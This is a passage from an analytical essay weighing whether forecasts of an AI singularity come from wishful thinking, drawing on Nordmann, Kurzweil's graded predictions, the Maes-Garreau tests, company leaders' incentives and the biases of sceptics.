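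Nordmann expected believers to answer with a chart showing productivity almost flat until about 1750 and then rising sharply. He attributed the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and said this was different from technological progress. But he separated the two too quickly. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow estimated that technical change, broadly defined, accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

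Nordmann's next argument is stronger. He says that even if computing improves exponentially, believers have no right to assume that other fields will too. His example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extended this trend and expected the method to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, and that nobody knew enough about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

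The trend did not continue. A 20-fold improvement every four years would have reached the speed of speech, about 150 words a minute, by around 2013. In 2021 researchers at Stanford reported 90 characters a minute from a paralysed man who imagined writing by hand. That is 18 times the 2006 figure, whereas the trend implied about 75,000 times. Two teams reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Their systems read the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat as a person tries to speak. Nordmann was right about the date, but these systems avoid the obstacle he thought critical, because the user no longer has to concentrate on each letter.

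His other example was the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from a drop of blood. He doubted that a second Moore's law would transform medical diagnosis, because doctors already had more data than they could use. The company Theranos later promised hundreds of tests from a finger prick and reached a valuation of about $9 billion, but its technology didn't work reliably. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

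Elsewhere in biology, DNA sequencing did follow something like a second Moore's law. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $9 million in early 2007 to under $1,500 by late 2015, far faster than the price of computing. Cheap sequencing has changed the treatment of some cancers and the diagnosis of rare diseases, but medicine as a whole has not improved nearly as fast. This supports Nordmann's deeper point that rapid growth in data does not necessarily bring equally rapid gains in health.

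Nordmann also objected to applying Moore's law to the study of the mind, and of his objections this one has held up worst. More computing power did make machines more capable, and researchers can now estimate in advance how much a given improvement will require. They made these gains without the understanding of the brain that he thought was missing.

### Trust between experts

Nordmann then asks why intelligent people accept such stories. He says experts are sceptical of extravagant claims in their own field, but large projects now combine many fields, and nobody can judge them all. An engineer has to trust a physiologist, who has to trust a computer scientist. Everyone wants the project to succeed, so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

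Europe's Human Brain Project fits this description closely. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the project as one of two research flagships, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter the following year, and Markram soon lost control of the project. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced useful brain maps and software but no simulated brain.

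AlphaFold also combined several fields, and it worked. The difference is that biologists could test it. Every two years, the organisers of a competition ask teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published, so a team's enthusiasm can't affect its score. Trust between experts is dangerous mainly when no such test exists. Such trust can explain how a false claim survives, but doesn't prove that a particular claim is false.

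### Comparisons with religion

Nordmann calls the singularity a myth, and other critics have compared it to specific religious beliefs. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray compares Kurzweil with two earlier groups who hoped science would defeat death. Victorian psychical researchers looked for evidence of an afterlife in messages from mediums. The Bolshevik "God-builders" thought a future science might make people immortal, and one of them helped plan the preservation of Lenin's body.

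Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the books of Moravec and Kurzweil share a structure with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the writers feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a perfect one to replace it, where people will live in new and better bodies. Geraci mainly wanted to explain why these ideas appeal to people and how they help researchers win attention and funding.

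Believers have noticed the resemblance too. In an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it an "ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for a singularity was appearing as religious excitement about the year 2000 grew. The engineer Anthony Levandowski went further and founded a church devoted to AI. He closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to a civil-rights charity. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, in The MIT Press Reader, reports that he announced a revival in 2023 and said a couple of thousand people had joined him.

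A resemblance to religion is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it can't replace that examination. Prophets described the end of the world long before the atomic bomb gave people a realistic way to end civilisation. Michael Shermer, who wrote a column for sceptics, makes a more modest claim in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, where he says he becomes suspicious when forecasters expect the most important event in history to happen in their own lifetimes. He would like to hear someone, for once, predict it for a distant year such as 7510.

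In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello examined the reasons for believing in the singularity rather than the belief's resemblance to religion. They compared it with belief in miracles, since both concern events that are important, unseen and distant in time. A rational belief in such an event needs either a sound argument from plausible premises or good empirical evidence. They found neither for an intelligence explosion and concluded that believers rely on faith. They noted that this doesn't mean the singularity won't happen.

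The charge of wishful thinking was fair in 2012, when almost nobody had measured AI's effect on AI research. By 2026 researchers had measured time horizons, the strength of diminishing returns and the speedup inside one leading company. The results don't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen, so certainty about it still rests on faith alone, but they give some basis for assigning it a substantial probability.

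### Kurzweil's father

The science journalist Adam Becker revived the charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the ideas of technology leaders. He begins his chapter on the singularity with Kurzweil's father, a conductor who fled Austria in 1938 and died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's papers and possessions. He expects AI to create a version of his father by combining them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. He has already fed his father's writings into a language model and talked to the model.

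Kurzweil is open about this motive. He has said that he made "an issue of overcoming death", and he told an audience in 2024 that some of them would live for 500 years. Becker calls Kurzweil's method "wishcasting", particularly his confidence that a new technology will always arrive on schedule when an old one reaches its limits. Becker's counterexample is the top speed of human travel, which rose as people moved from horses to trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets. Three astronauts reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon in 1969, and nobody had gone faster when Becker wrote.

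Nanotechnology is a better test of whether Kurzweil's wishes affect his forecasts, because his hopes for the body depend on it. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In a published debate in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, answered that nobody can make molecules react as required just by pushing them together. Kurzweil judged that Drexler had won. In 2005 he predicted that in the 2020s such devices would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials.

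No such device exists in 2026. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for building real molecular machines, told Becker that it makes no sense to design them like cars or bicycles. Kurzweil said in 2024 that researchers had "actually shown" how nanotechnology could fit a computer as powerful as all human brains combined into one litre. Becker replies that there is only a sketch, based on technology nobody has built. Kurzweil has kept this belief despite little progress, and he needs it to be true if he is to get his father back. This is one of the better examples of wishful thinking in his work, though an engineer with no interest in immortality might have made the same mistake out of stubbornness.

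### Dates and lifetimes

One way to look for wishful thinking is to compare forecasters' dates with their ages. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, did this in 1993 with colleagues who hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. According to a book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she gave a talk in which she plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn 70, and the two matched for every colleague. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

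Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a general rule in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The "point" is the latest date a prediction can come true while the forecaster is still alive. Kelly proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall before that point. He collected every prediction of the singularity he could find and reported that half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100.

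This is much weaker than Maes's result, because a 40-year-old who will live to 100 can predict any date in the next 60 years and still fit Kelly's law. Half is also not "most".

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stronger version of the charge, that people expect AI just in time to save them. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They then subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so a result near zero would fit the charge. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, came within five years of zero.

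Some would have done so by chance. If the differences were spread evenly over 60 years, for example, about one in six would fall in that ten-year window, or nine of the 55, which is not much below twelve.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their life, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger ones. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking was not a major influence on the predicted dates.

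But the tests may have used the wrong kind of prediction. Human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from death, but the singularity or a copied mind might, and Maes and Kelly had asked about those. Kurzweil fits the pattern well. An American man of his age in 2005 could expect to live until about 2028, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. His date for the singularity is 2045, when he would be 97.

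Kurzweil kept his 2045 date for the singularity when he lowered his estimate of the brain's processing power. Someone who was simply choosing the most hopeful date would have moved it earlier, so loyalty to a published forecast explains this better than hope does.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that about a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to matter but too late for the forecaster to be proved wrong any time soon. They reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but that result came from a mistake. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert. The mistake doesn't affect the test of lifespans.

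Armstrong then compared the groups again:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were extremely sparse, but people who had built their careers on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, which fits the charge of wishful thinking. That is only one explanation. People who already think general AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it, and those who work on it may know more about it.

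### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has put dates on enough predictions that other people can grade them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and counted three as wrong, 17 as partly correct and 127, or 86%, as correct. His admirers still use that figure. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeats it in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026), which also places the singularity within the lifespan of "everyone reading this".

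Stuart Armstrong organised an independent review, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. According to his account of the method, nine people took part, recruited from the futurology section of Reddit and from LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about advanced AI. A second group came from a volunteering website. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

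| Predictions for | Who graded them | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86%, plus 12% partly correct | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Volunteers from the website | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers weren't a random sample, and they disagreed widely about some vague statements. Commenters on Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers didn't know how far a technology had spread, or preferred to be pessimistic. The count also depends on how someone divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that most local roads wouldn't change.

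These problems don't close the gap between 86% and 42%. Armstrong judged Kurzweil very poor at assessing himself but still an "acceptable prognosticator", since even 30% is good for such specific predictions. Nobody has graded other forecasters of 1999 in the same way, so it's hard to say whether Kurzweil did better than his rivals. His generous grading of his own predictions is good evidence of bias, but pride could explain that bias as easily as hope.

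One commenter noticed that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but much more accurate about software, including speech recognition and translation. His errors about biology fit the idea that he is hoping to escape death. But the five predictions for 2019 that every grader called false were all about virtual reality and realistic video calls, which have little to do with living longer. He seems to expect most technologies too early, whether or not they could extend his life.

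### Company heads and their money

For the people who run AI companies, money is a more obvious motive than immortality. They need investors to pay for enormous computers, and investors pay more if they expect the computers to transform the world. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Becker says that technology leaders have found a worldview, "almost a religious faith", in which whatever makes them rich also helps humanity. He isn't accusing them of lying, since he also calls them "true believers", and people can sincerely believe something because it is convenient.

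Musk's financial interest is unusually direct. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that could be worth about $1 trillion to him, with targets that include delivering a million robots. That month he predicted that work would become optional. He also has a record of optimism about products he sells. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began carrying passengers in a few robotaxis in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

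Promises about AI may also depend on the audience. Amodei promised investors an "age of miracles" three months after calling talk of AI curing cancer a cliché. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since a cliché can be true, but he made the bolder one when his company was about to sell shares.

Still, financial interest doesn't reliably predict who declares a singularity. Huang, whose company profits from almost every large AI project, dismissed the idea as made up. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though he could still gain power and fame from its success. Investors have reason to discount any forecast that helps to sell something, but the seller's motive doesn't show how wrong the forecast is. To judge that, they need outside evidence, much of which the companies control.

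### Believers who are afraid

Many people who expect a singularity dread it. Yudkowsky helped found his research institute in 2000 to bring the singularity about sooner. He later came to believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but he still expected it to arrive. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about dangers that his life's work had helped create.

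The wish to live forever can't explain predictions that AI will bring disaster. A critic might answer that predicting doom also makes people feel important, or that frightening talk advertises how powerful the technology is. Both are possible. But if both hope and fear count as evidence of wishful thinking, no belief about AI could be cleared of the charge.

AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If optimists and people who fear AI give similar dates, hope probably isn't influencing their predictions.

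### Comforting doubts

Sceptics can be prone to wishful thinking too. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that emotion and experience coloured his own views as much as they did Kurzweil's. People may doubt the singularity because they want their skills to stay valuable or the human mind to be special.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) inspired many people to study AI, spent decades arguing that human-level machines were very far off. His former student Melanie Mitchell has described how much the prospect of their arriving sooner upset him. He feared that creativity and feeling would turn out to be shallow enough for a simple program to imitate. In June 2022 he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" and published a set of absurd questions that it had answered confidently.

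About a year later he said in an interview that he had been wrong. Systems like ChatGPT had convinced him that AI might soon far surpass human intelligence, and he described the collapse of his old beliefs as traumatic. He changed his mind because of the evidence, even though he had wanted to be right. That doesn't show that his new view is correct, and people who abandon a strong belief can overcorrect.

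In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

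These forecasters may have been too cautious for reasons other than comfort, such as the long history of failed promises about AI. But their errors show that doubt is not automatically unbiased. Becker's book contains a similar error. He says that personal computers generally perform about a trillion operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's lowest estimate for the brain. That may be true of an ordinary laptop's processor, but a graphics card costing about $1,000 had passed Kurzweil's lowest estimate in 16-bit arithmetic seven years before the book came out. Becker also quotes Brooks's warning in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long period of disappointment, might come soon. Over the next two years, AI systems improved on almost every test researchers gave them.

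### Where the charge is strongest

Wishful thinking is most likely to distort a forecast when measurements are scarce and the outcome matters personally to the forecaster. The charge is therefore weakest against claims about the growth of computing power, which anyone can check. It is also fairly weak against the claim that computing power helps make machines more capable, since doubters have made some of the largest errors on that question.

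The charge of wishful thinking has more force against predictions that AI will soon improve itself without help. The best evidence for them comes from companies that gain from the claim, and nobody has observed the later rounds of self-improvement that an intelligence explosion depends on. The charge has even more force against predictions of rapid cures. Doctors know roughly how long trials take and how often promising drugs fail, so a forecast that sets those figures aside needs a good reason. Predictions of explosive economic growth are harder to judge. Readers can see which assumptions are optimistic when economists publish them, but not when a chief executive just promises abundance.

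The charge is strongest against the belief that the singularity will turn out well for people in general. Kurzweil writes that he would expect the intelligence arising from it "to have great respect for their biological heritage", but a machine's origins give it no reason to respect anyone. Becker describes Altman as proposing to deal with climate change by building a superintelligence and asking it for three things, much like wishes. As Becker points out, the world already has much of the technology it needs to cut emissions, and the harder problem is getting people and governments to agree to use it. A more intelligent machine could suggest a better plan, but it would still have to persuade or overrule them.
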